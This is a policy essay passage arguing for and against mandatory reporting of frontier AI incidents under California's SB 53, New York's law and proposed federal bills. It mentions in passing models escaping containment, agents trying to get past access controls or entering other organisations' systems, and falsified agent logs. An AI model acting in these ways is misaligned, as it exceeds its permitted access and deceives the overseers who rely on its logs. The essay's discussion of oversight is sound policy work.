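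The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress have put forward three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

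### The case for mandatory reporting

Without a duty to report, the public learns most about the companies that choose to be open. When KQED wrote about the breach in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Other companies' models may also have escaped, and Meta disclosed an incident later that summer. If every company has to report, an honest company no longer looks more dangerous than competitors that would otherwise have stayed silent.

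Governments also need the information to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting early risks entrenching bad policies and waiting leaves people exposed. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence in the meantime, and calls on California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The current reporting thresholds hinder this because they tend to be met only after harm has occurred, while evidence about a catastrophe is most useful beforehand.

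The studies of American hospitals showed that a duty to report doesn't guarantee reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Protecting employees is therefore essential to the reporting system, since an employee may be the only person who knows that a report is missing.

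### The case against

Companies may write their reports to protect themselves, so a report could arrive on time but teach its readers little. A report to Cal OES has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A lawyer will be reluctant to explain this plainly when the state can pass the report to other agencies. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, note that companies reporting in New York can qualify their liability by distinguishing what they controlled from what third parties did.

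Aviation reduces this problem by having NASA receive pilots' reports and barring the FAA from using them to punish the sender. Neither state gives AI companies a similar assurance. A state could promise not to use a complete report filed promptly as evidence for a fine, and still punish the company using evidence it found elsewhere. People harmed by the incident should still be able to sue.

A second objection is that regulators will receive more reports than they can read. An office with five analysts who each examine four reports a day could handle about 4,400 in a year of 220 working days. If the law covered every failed attempt by an agent to get past an access control, and companies sent 30,000 reports, the analysts would read about 15% of them. This is a good reason not to require a separate report for every failed attempt. The objection is weak against current American laws, under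 which even the Hugging Face breach did not produce a mandatory report. Requiring reports when an agent enters another organisation's systems would probably add a manageable number.

The most serious objection to a reporting duty triggered by discovery is that it can discourage companies from investigating. Suppose a company sees a gap in an agent's log. Investigating would save it $1.5 million by catching a fault early, but would also carry a 40% chance of finding a reportable incident, which would cost it $5 million in lost business. The expected loss of $2 million exceeds the saving, so a company that cared only about money would not investigate.

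California's fine is too small to make the company report an incident it discovers. In this example, reporting would cost the company $5 million, while hiding the incident would cost at most $1 million in fines, although the company would surely also lose business if it were caught.

New York's "reasonable belief" rule helps a little, because a company that already has the facts can't postpone its deadline by putting off a decision. But the rule doesn't help when nobody has collected the facts. To address that, a law would have to require companies to keep agents' logs and investigate certain warning signs, such as a falsified log or an unexplained login, whether or not they expect to find anything reportable. An auditor could then check whether the company had done so.
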